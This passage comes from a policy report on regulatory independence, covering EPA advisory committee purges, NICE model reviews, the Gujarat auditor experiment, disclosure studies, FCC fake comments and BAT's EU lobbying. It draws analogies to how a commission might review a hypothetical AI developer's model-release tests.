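Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to advise the EPA on limits for common pollutants such as soot and ozone. The committee has seven members, one of whom must be a physician. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important way from the committee's recommendation, the agency must explain why.

Courts have enforced this duty. In 2006 EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the limit back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough. In 2013 the same court upheld a health limit for ozone weaker than the committee had advised, because it accepted EPA's explanation. A lawyer writing in Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* therefore goes slightly too far in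 calling agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review." Still, the EPA committee has a power that the FDA's committees lack, since a firm or an environmental group can use its advice to challenge the agency in court.

An advisory committee's influence also gives people a reason to fight over who sits on it. In 2017 EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees, arguing that grantees were not independent of the agency. The ban affected university scientists most and placed no similar restriction on people funded by the companies EPA regulates. Two federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020, one because EPA had not justified departing from existing ethics rules, and EPA dropped it.

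In 2018 EPA also disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists on particulate pollution that had been helping the seven-member committee. The specialists met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They recommended cutting the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms to between 8 and 10. The official committee was divided, and EPA kept the limit at 12 in 2020.

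The specialists' advice had no official standing, but it prevailed after a change of government. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the committee's members and appointed seven people, including two Trump appointees it had just removed, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. Most of the new committee recommended 8 to 10 micrograms, and EPA set the limit at 9 in 2024. The new committee's recommendation was not fully independent of the specialists' advice, because its chair, Lianne Sheppard, had also sat on the disbanded panel.

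In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the committee again, along with EPA's larger Science Advisory Board (Michigan Public, 2025). EPA said it was reversing the politicisation of both bodies under Biden. The clean air seats then stayed empty for more than a year. In March 2026 the administrator, Lee Zeldin, chose no academic researchers, who usually fill most of the seats, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026).

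The members named in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026) include employees of a steel company and a carbon products company, two state regulators and, as chair, the consultant who led the committee in 2019. The committee's physician is an eye doctor and political commentator. Joselow (2026) reported for the New York Times that physicians with research experience in the health effects of air pollution had held the physician's seat for the past 50 years.

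The dismissals have not undone earlier members' advice. According to *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the 2024 soot limit in June 2026, even though EPA had asked the court to strike it down. The new committee is more likely to affect the current reviews of ozone, lead and nitrogen oxides.

### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

Outside review can also support a conclusion that industry dislikes. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported that adults in the most polluted of six American cities had a death rate 26 per cent higher than adults in the least polluted one, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one in writing its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality.

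Harvard instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and motor vehicle makers had set up in 1980 and funded in equal shares. The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the reanalysis and held a competition to choose the analysts. The winning team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, checked the data files against original records, repeated the calculations, and tested other statistical models and other possible causes of the deaths.

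In 2000 the team reported its own figure of 28 per cent. The link between fine particles and deaths held up in most of the alternative analyses. It was stronger among less educated people, and in the larger study it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide. Because the reanalysis used the same participants, it could not rule out some unmeasured difference between the cities, but it largely dispelled the suspicion that Harvard was hiding errors.

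Carmakers would have had trouble dismissing a result they had helped pay for, as would environmental groups if the study had failed. Joint funding therefore gives a neutral investigator some of the credibility that would otherwise come from having advocates on both sides. The institute could also examine data that Harvard could not publish. An AI developer might similarly show its test logs to a jointly funded body even if it refused to publish them. The drawback was that the report appeared three years after EPA had issued the limits.

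### Checking company models at NICE

NICE judges a medicine largely by the cost of gaining one quality-adjusted life year, which is a year in full health or its equivalent. The company's submission includes a computer model that estimates this cost. Before the company submits, NICE publishes a scope that names the patients, rival treatments and outcomes to consider, and the company must justify any different comparison.

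A university group then checks the submission, corrects errors and reruns the model with assumptions it finds more plausible. Suppose a drug costs £30,000 more than existing treatment. The company assumes the benefit lasts for life and produces 1.5 extra quality-adjusted years, at £20,000 each. The university group thinks the trial supports only a few years of benefit, which halves the gain to 0.75 and doubles the cost to £40,000 per quality-adjusted year. For most of its history, NICE has usually accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted year, so this assumption could decide whether it accepts the drug.

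Company estimates tend to be more favourable. In NICE's early appraisals, university groups often built their own models. Alec Miners and colleagues compared the two sets of estimates in the *BMJ* in 2005 and found that the manufacturers' costs per year gained were significantly lower on average. Feng Xie and Ting Zhou found a similar pattern in 2022 across thousands of published studies worldwide, where cost estimates were about a third lower in industry-sponsored studies than in others. Companies may sponsor studies mainly of products that are good value, which would explain some of this difference. It cannot explain what Miners and colleagues found, because both sides were estimating the value of the same treatments. Nobody knows the true values, though, so the university groups might have been too pessimistic.

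NICE's system gives the best evidence here that independent reviewers reach different conclusions from the applicant. The reviewers have the company's working model, a specific case to challenge and a committee that must choose between competing assumptions. An unfavourable review can also lead a company to offer a larger discount. But in most appraisals since the mid-2000s, the university group has started from the company's model instead of building its own, so it may accept parts of the structure that a new team would have designed differently. NICE reduces this risk by first fixing the main comparison in the scope. If Arden's commission had published a scope that required a test with hacking tools, a reviewer could have reported immediately that the 200 questions did not meet it.

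### Independence from industry and from politicians

Conflict-of-interest rules keep people with financial ties to companies off a panel, but they do little to stop a politician from choosing members who will give a convenient answer. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies report on the FDA's committees, drew a related distinction between financial conflicts and "intellectual bias". A scientist with no financial ties may still have firm views that the official who picks her knows well.

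Political control can also let industry influence back in. Health officials appointed a new committee on peptides, so the peptide businesses did not have to win over the old academic one. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had already spoken in favour of wider access to peptides. By contrast, EPA's specialists on particulates stayed independent of politicians after 2018 because they had lost their official role, but they also lost any direct influence on the decision.

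Administrations of both American parties have dismissed advisory board members early. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) describes each administration purging its predecessor's boards. The makeup of the resulting boards has varied. The Science Advisory Board that Zeldin named in April 2026 has 21 academics among its 37 members, while his clean air committee has no academic researchers.

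When an agency must answer its panel's advice, control of appointments becomes more valuable. When EPA's committee consisted mainly of pollution researchers, the agency had to justify setting weaker limits than they recommended. If the new members recommend weaker limits, a future administration that wants stricter ones will have to justify the difference. Courts might give less weight to advice from a panel with little relevant expertise, but no ruling has settled how much repeated purges reduce that weight.

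Legislators could make a panel harder to remake by giving members fixed, overlapping terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct. They could also reserve seats for nominees of scientific bodies, and specify the expertise for each seat more precisely than the word "physician" does. NICE's university groups have some protection because their contracts come from a research funder and each group handles many different drugs. Politicians can still change how the groups' findings are used. In December 2025 the British government agreed with the United States to raise NICE's usual cost range to £25,000–£35,000, which helps drug companies without changing any academic review. Nobody has tested whether fixed terms would have prevented the American purges, so the case for them rests on how the purges happened.

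### Whether there are enough experts without ties

A common objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules, which has some support, is that the best experts all work with industry. When the FDA considered the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. The FDA's 2025 policy on company employees makes an exception for expertise that nobody else has.

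The shortage of experts without conflicts of interest is often smaller than people claim. Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the FDA's 16 committees had conflict rates of 20 per cent or less, while one had a rate of 51 per cent. Differences between medical fields may explain part of this gap, but recruiting effort probably explains some of it too. *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers* (Reilly, 2025) reports that EPA had 64 nominees for the seven seats on its clean air committee. Not all of them were suitable or free of ties, but many were academics, so a lack of candidates does not explain why no academic got a seat.

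Agencies sometimes create their own shortages of experts. In May 2025 a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting temporary specialists for a meeting on four cancer drugs, and an insider told BioSpace that the result was "absolute chaos." In September 2026 the FDA began a nationwide search to fill its committee vacancies (FDA, 2026).

An agency can also draw on a conflicted expert's knowledge without giving that expert a vote. The muraglitazar committee could have heard its cardiologist as a witness and then voted without him. Pham-Kanter's results suggest a narrower rule, which would bar members whose only ties are to the applicant but admit those who also work with its competitors. But in Lurie's smaller sample, people with ties to competitors were 20 per cent more likely than others to vote for the drug. He suggested that any industry tie might indicate a friendlier attitude to industry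 in general.

The objection is probably stronger for frontier AI, since few people outside the developers have studied the newest models closely. Evaluation groups such as METR have some of the necessary skills, and a panel could add security researchers who know how to attack a network but have never worked with language models. Admitting experts with ties to several developers would make sense when the panel is judging one company's model, because the developers are rivals. It would be riskier when the panel is advising on a rule for all developers, such as how long reviews should last, because they might all want the same answer.

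## Controlled experiments on auditors, disclosure and assigned criticism

Committee records cannot show whether a tie to a company changes an expert's vote or the company seeks out experts who already agree with it. Researchers can separate the two by assigning ties, disclosures or critics at random, because the groups are then alike on average in everything else. They have run such experiments with pollution auditors in India, students advising each other for money, and doctors reading summaries of drug trials. None of these people were deciding whether to release an AI model, so the relevance of the results depends on how closely their situations resemble a regulator's.

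### Changing who hires the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler gases, and reports to the state pollution board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules already contained common safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

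Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards had failed. Officials, auditors and plant representatives all told them that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

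Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. At these plants, the researchers picked each auditor at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

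Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two systems. A reading counts as just below the limit if it was between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
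| Airborne particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors had apparently invented passing numbers that would not attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they too reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group, so it is unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest firms.

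About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the other group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

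The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants polluting at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of those against plants only slightly above it. More honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad result carried a high risk of severe penalties. Honest tests of an AI model might likewise change little if a developer could release the model whatever the score.

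The reform combined several changes, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at once, so this comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite occasional checks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. A government that paid AI testers from a central fund but let developers choose them would be relying on an arrangement that the experiment did not test.

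The study is still the best experimental evidence here for AI policy, because the firms, regulator and penalties were real, and AI developers also often choose and pay their outside testers. But a pollution reading is easier to check than a test of a frontier model. Gujarat's auditors measured a short list of pollutants with standard equipment, and a second team could repeat the measurements a few days later. Repeating a test on a frontier model would require the same version of the model, equally good access and much rarer skills. Random assignment is also easier with the 34 audit firms active in the second year than with a handful of capable AI testers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where they need a long time to learn a client's business.

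Both groups of auditors measured the same pollutants against the same limits, so the experiment is evidence about whether auditors report honestly, not about who should choose what they measure. If Arden's commission had assigned a tester at random, paid her from public funds and checked her work, she would have asked the model the 200 questions and truthfully reported a score of 41 per cent.

### Telling people about a conflict

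Everyone involved in Gujarat's audits knew who paid for them, but the reports were still false, and the board mostly treated them as a formality. Disclosure is meant to let readers correct for a known bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can make that correction, and found that disclosure can also make the advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which had 147 student participants. Some estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and they earned more for accurate estimates. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. One group of advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimate was too high, and estimators received a note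 disclosing this incentive in only half of these conditions.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, a little too low, because people tend to underestimate coins in a jar. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The advisers also gave private estimates, which they were paid to make accurately. With an undisclosed conflict, their advice was $3.32 above their private estimate on average. With disclosure, the gap was more than $7.

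Estimators would have had to subtract about $4 more from the advice to cancel the extra exaggeration that came with disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they did not subtract enough, so disclosure left them with less money and their advisers with more. The same thing happened in a later experiment where people estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh. This outcome is worse than Crawford and Sobel's model allows, because the decision-maker in their model is not misled on average.

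*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The evidence for the second reason was stronger, because participants judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. Results for the first were mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to ignore an obvious exaggeration.

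A number can also influence listeners even when they know it is unreliable. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each first saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer in that direction. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference. Arden's 60 per cent line might shape the commission's discussion in the same way, even if every commissioner knew who had proposed it.

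Disclosure can make bad advice harder to refuse. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two die rolls, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers would gain only if the person picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict of interest, compared with 81 per cent if the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

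People were far less likely to follow the bad advice when someone other than the adviser secretly told them about the conflict. Choosing in private or after a cooling-off period also helped them resist it. An official who reads about a funding tie in the docket, alone at her desk, is closer to these conditions than one who hears about it from a company's representative in a meeting.

Regulators also have some advantages over students guessing about coins. They deal with the same companies for years, can demand evidence and can sometimes punish deception. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure seemed to work better when people could punish advisers or had many rounds of feedback. They doubt that either is practical in most real situations, where bias is hard to identify and people get few chances to learn from experience. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of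 Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments with good results make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The engineers who wrote Arden's 200 questions might believe in them, and then there would be no deliberate lie for regulators to notice.

The increase in exaggeration may be smaller when a developer speaks for itself. Its representatives expect to be treated as advocates, so disclosure gives them little additional permission to exaggerate. A university scientist with a grant from the developer is more like the students, because disclosure could weaken her professional duty to be neutral. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Such competition would not help much in a release decision, since a regulator that needs to know about Arden's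 model cannot ask another developer instead.

A second opinion looks more promising. In one of the 2011 experiments, people barely discounted a single piece of conflicted advice, whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but they gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. This worked only when both advisers' interests were disclosed, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both opinions arrived at the same time. An independent test that reached the commission two months after Arden's would not meet the last condition.

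### How doctors read sponsored trials

Doctors may be better stand-ins for a regulator's scientific staff, since judging technical evidence is part of their job. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American internists to read summaries of drug trials. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that each doctor read about three invented drugs. The trials varied in quality, and each summary named either a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or mentioned no funder.

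The doctors recognised the differences in quality between the trials. At equal quality, they had less confidence in the industry-funded trials, and the odds that they would prescribe the drugs were about half as high with industry funding as with NIH funding. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that they marked down even large, well-designed trials, which worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder.

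*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012), a physician's response, defends the doctors by arguing that no summary can include every decision that might slant a trial. The Cochrane review supports this, since sponsored trials passed the usual quality checks about as often as others and still favoured the sponsor. But the doctors' scepticism was crude, because the funder's name doesn't show which trials are slanted. A doctor who trusts every sponsored trial a little less will be too hard on the fair ones and may still be too easy on the slanted ones.

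The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. Two experiments that hid their purpose found much smaller effects. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented antipsychotic trial, and 395 completed the survey. They rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet when asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the same psychiatrists gave an average agreement of 8 out of 10, a belief they apparently hadn't applied to the trial they had just rated.

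In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues asked 354 French general practitioners to read one trial summary each. The summaries came from 75 real trials, all funded by industry and favourable to the drug, with identifying details removed. Compared with summaries that mentioned neither funding nor conflicts of interest, average confidence in the trial was 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when the summary named the funder, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study could detect only large effects, so disclosing both might still lower confidence by a full point.

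In theory, disclosure should matter most when readers are experts who did not already know about the funding. The Dutch and French experiments were fair tests of that prediction and gave it little support. Kesselheim's result may show what experts do when something directs their attention to the funder. If so, disclosure would help an agency more if its reviewers had to respond to it, for instance by looking for independent confirmation of any sponsored result they rely on. None of these experiments required participants to do that.

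The doctors also spent only a short time on a summary, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. An agency reviewer may spend weeks with the full data. If the company has handed it over and someone has told her what to look for, she can check for flaws directly and has less need to infer them from the funder's name.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A critic could be assigned solely to find such flaws, and management researchers have tested two ways of arranging this. In devil's advocacy, a person or group attacks a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear, although *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry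 effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes past research as showing that both techniques improve on such advice.

These results are better than the advocates model would suggest for critics whose pay does not depend on the outcome. The critics had an easy job, though, because they typically worked from a written business case that contained the relevant facts and did not have to gather evidence or persuade a company to share it. Many participants in this field have been students, but Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested the technique on middle managers whose work included strategic planning.

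In two experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a critic has to believe her own argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and saw arguments that appeared to come from other people but that the researchers had written beforehand. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups a third argued for a high amount, either because she believed it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases.

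Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while those who had faced sincere dissent thought more broadly. In the second experiment, the researchers counted and rated the solutions people proposed. People who faced the sincere dissenter did better than those who faced any of three kinds of devil's advocate. One of these devil's advocates was known to agree with the position she had to defend, but her real opinion didn't help much once people knew she was playing a part.

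Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, and Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. An agency with no dissenters would probably still gain from assigning a critic. But Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and proposals, and more original thinking does not always produce more accurate decisions.

Arden's commission would do better to hire the security researcher who already doubts the 200 questions than to tell a member of staff to object to them. But officials who choose a known sceptic are also choosing her opinion, much as a minister can when picking a committee. Her sincerity would matter less if she could run tests. The critic in Nemeth's experiments had only arguments, whereas if a reviewer gets the model to break into a practice network, the commissioners can check that result whatever they think of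 her motives.

Scientific journals provide a closer parallel to a reviewer examining a technical submission. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal. Each manuscript got an additional statistical reviewer, reviewers with a suggested checklist, both, or neither. The statistical reviewers improved the manuscripts. Since the research was already complete, they could ask authors to explain their methods or redo an analysis, but could not make them collect different data. A reviewer who first sees Arden's case after the tests are over has the same problem, unless the commission gives her the model and enough time to test it herself.

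## Case histories from telecom, tobacco and chemical regulation

Most evidence on hidden corporate influence comes from outside the official record: a prosecutor's investigation, company papers disclosed in lawsuits, and committee members who resigned in protest. Dockets often don't reveal this influence because they contain only what people chose or were obliged to file, and experiments cannot show what companies do when they think nobody is watching.

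Such cases are a poor guide to how common a tactic is, because people investigated them after something looked wrong or a lawsuit opened a company's files. Suppose investigators examine 20 suspicious rules out of 1,000 and find hidden funding behind 15. The total number of rules with hidden funding could be anything from 15 to 995. The cases are more useful for testing the design of a procedure, since a single company getting around it is enough to reveal a gap.

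### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecom companies, proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. Four years later the New York attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

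About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast according to Common Dreams (2021), spent $4.2 million on it. Law & Crime quotes James's finding that the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, advised colleagues by email to make sure Pai could talk about the large number of comments on his side. Pai already favoured repeal, so the campaign was meant to help him defend the decision.

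Most of the names were supposed to come from marketing websites that offered people gift cards or free trials for their personal details and also invited them to join the campaign. But nearly every company hired to sign people up made up the responses. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* follows one chain of contractors. The industry group's political consultancy passed the work to a second company, which gave it to a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach, and most of the rest from comments it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

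James found that the organisers had ignored warning signs. She found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, and did not conclude that they had broken New York law. In 2021, three of the suppliers agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, and in 2023 three more agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Because the companies funding the campaign worked through so many contractors, they could get millions of comments without learning where the comments came from.

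On the other side of the debate, about 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, and one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The fraud probably did not change the rule. In its repeal order, the FCC wrote that it had not relied on comments without substance and had no legal duty to check commenters' identities. An agency has to answer significant arguments, and a million copies of one sentence contain at most one. This gave the FCC some protection against the fakes, but it also meant that millions of real people who only stated a preference had no influence. Their comments were also hard to use as a measure of public opinion.

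Besides their work on the FCC docket, the three suppliers that settled in 2021 had worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped generate over a million comments for the FCC, EPA and an offshore energy regulator. Agencies could make such campaigns harder to run by requiring anyone who submits comments in bulk to name the client and keep proof of consent.

A journal article can disguise industry advocacy better than form letters can. In *Information Laundering, Economists and Ajit Pai's Race*, published by the Benton Institute, media scholars Jeff Pooley and Dwayne Winseck describe a 2017 article that argued the FCC had sidelined economists. CALinnovates, an advocacy group with AT&T among its members, had filed a longer version with the FCC the year before. The journal version did not mention the group. Five days after the article appeared, FCC Chairman Ajit Pai cited it in a speech announcing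 a new FCC economics office.

Pooley and Winseck supported net neutrality, and Pai might have created the office without the article. But a lawyer for CALinnovates confirmed the funding in a letter complaining about their reply. Readers of the docket could have seen that an advocacy group had submitted the paper, but readers of the journal could not. The tie was hardest to see where the work looked most independent, as with the corporate grants to nonprofits in "Hall of Mirrors". A disclosure duty would have to cover the study wherever it appears, not only the person who files it.

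### A public record of private meetings

The FCC lets companies meet its officials privately while it considers a rule, but they must report the meeting. Before 2011, they had to report a meeting only if they presented something new. The FCC's *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) extended the duty to every oral presentation and required a list of everyone present. The FCC considered banning private meetings but decided that it needed the information. It also decided against recording them all because that would be impractical.

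Under the FCC's current rule, set out in eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings*, people who meet with officials normally have two business days to file a summary of the data and arguments they presented. The summary generally must be longer than one or two sentences. In roughly the last week before a vote, they may make presentations only under certain exceptions, such as when an official requests one, and must report them the same day. The agency's enforcement bureau can fine people who break the rules, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Reforms Ex Parte Rules*.

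If Arden's commission had a reporting rule like the FCC's, and Arden presented its 200 questions on a Tuesday, a security researcher could read about it by Thursday evening and ask for a meeting to present the practice network. But in an ordinary FCC rulemaking, the reporting duty starts only when the agency releases the proposed rule. If Arden had suggested the questions while officials were still writing the draft, it would not have had to report anything.

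In 2011, the FCC also postponed deciding whether visitors must reveal the "real parties in interest" behind them. An attendee list can therefore show that a coalition came to a meeting but not which companies funded it.

Access to information can matter as much as access to officials. In *Telecommunications* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some companies and groups learned early which rules the FCC would soon vote on, while others found out only from the public agenda, by which time most lobbying had to stop. GAO recommended giving everyone equal access to this information, and the FCC took no position on the recommendation, according to GAO's summary. In 2017 the FCC began publishing draft decisions about three weeks before a vote, which closed much of this gap.

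There is almost no evidence that the meeting rules have changed outcomes. The FCC defended the 2011 reform on grounds of fairness and public confidence. It also noted that most visitors already filed at least a brief notice, so the reform mainly added detail. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West et al., 2021) compared participation in programmes at the FCC, EPA and the workplace safety agency, but these agencies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one rule. Researchers could code FCC rules from before and after 2011, as Yackee did for transport rules, and test whether private meetings became a weaker predictor of success. Until someone does, the best-supported benefit is that outsiders can see who met whom once a proposal is public.

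### Seats on the broadband committee

In 2017 Pai also set up the Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee to recommend ways to build high-speed networks faster. Groups representing local governments, which control many of the streets and poles that networks need, nominated 26 people. The FCC appointed one of them, Mayor Sam Liccardo of San José, according to Broadband Breakfast. After complaints, the agency added two more municipal members, but industry still held more than 75 per cent of the 30 seats, as Route Fifty's *San José Mayor Quits FCC Broadband Group Citing ‘Predetermined, Industry-Favoring Outcome’* (2018) reports. Federal law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints but leaves agencies a lot of room to decide what that means.

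The committee's task also favoured the companies. The FCC had asked it how to remove regulatory barriers to investment, which treated local rules and fees as the problem from the start. Route Fifty quotes a complaint that some mayors had offered to charge companies nothing and still got no investment. If that was common, the committee might have given more useful advice had it been asked which neighbourhoods companies avoid and why.

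One group of members worked on a model code for cities to adopt. According to NACo, the National Association of Counties, Liccardo said that a single industry representative had completely rewritten the draft close to the deadline, leaving local members too little time to check hundreds of changes. Axios' *San Jose mayor quits FCC advisory committee* (2018) reports that he resigned in January 2018, complaining of the committee's industry-heavy membership. New York City's chief technology officer, Miguel Gamiño, later left too. After 100 hours of calls, he concluded that the committee was skewing its drafts towards industry priorities, according to Next TV's *Second BDAC Member Quits Over Charges of Industry Influence*.

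These accounts come from people who were losing the argument, and network builders do know a lot about what slows construction, but the seat numbers are harder to dismiss. The FCC made a partial response in July 2018, when it appointed a representative of the National League of Cities as the committee's vice chair (FCC, *Chairman Pai Announces New Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee Vice Chair*, 2018).

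That September the FCC limited the fees cities could charge for small wireless antennas, as the industry had wanted. Pai had made faster deployment a priority before the committee met, so its advice may have supported a decision he would have made anyway. The resignations drew attention to the committee's imbalance but removed two of its few local members.

### A tobacco company and the EU's rules for making rules

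British American Tobacco (BAT) tried to change how the European Union would make all its future decisions, whereas the broadband companies wanted a particular decision. Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2010) reconstructed BAT's campaign in *Working the System*, using internal papers that tobacco companies had to release after US lawsuits. They reviewed almost 6,800 documents, including 714 on BAT's attempts to influence regulatory reform in Europe, and interviewed 16 people, half of them current or former European Commission staff.

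In the mid-1990s British American Tobacco (BAT) was worried about bans on smoking in public places and on tobacco advertising. Its managers wanted to require the EU to complete a structured risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis before passing any law. Officials would then have to make a convincing case that second-hand smoke was harmful and that a ban would bring significant health benefits. BAT had studied a similar campaign by Philip Morris in America.

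A requirement to weigh costs and benefits can stop governments from passing wasteful laws, but it can also favor the companies being regulated. They hold most of the information about their own costs and can express them in money. The benefits of a health law are harder to measure because they are spread over many people and years, and people disagree about what a life is worth. Companies can also dispute every estimate in the analysis, which takes time.

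Suppose the law let Arden's commission delay a release only after showing that the benefits of delay exceeded the costs. Arden could submit sales forecasts showing that a 30-day delay would cost it $90 million, while the commission would have to put a price on cyberattacks that might never happen. This would give Arden a large advantage in every future decision. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described this kind of deck-stacking, but here a company was trying to do it.

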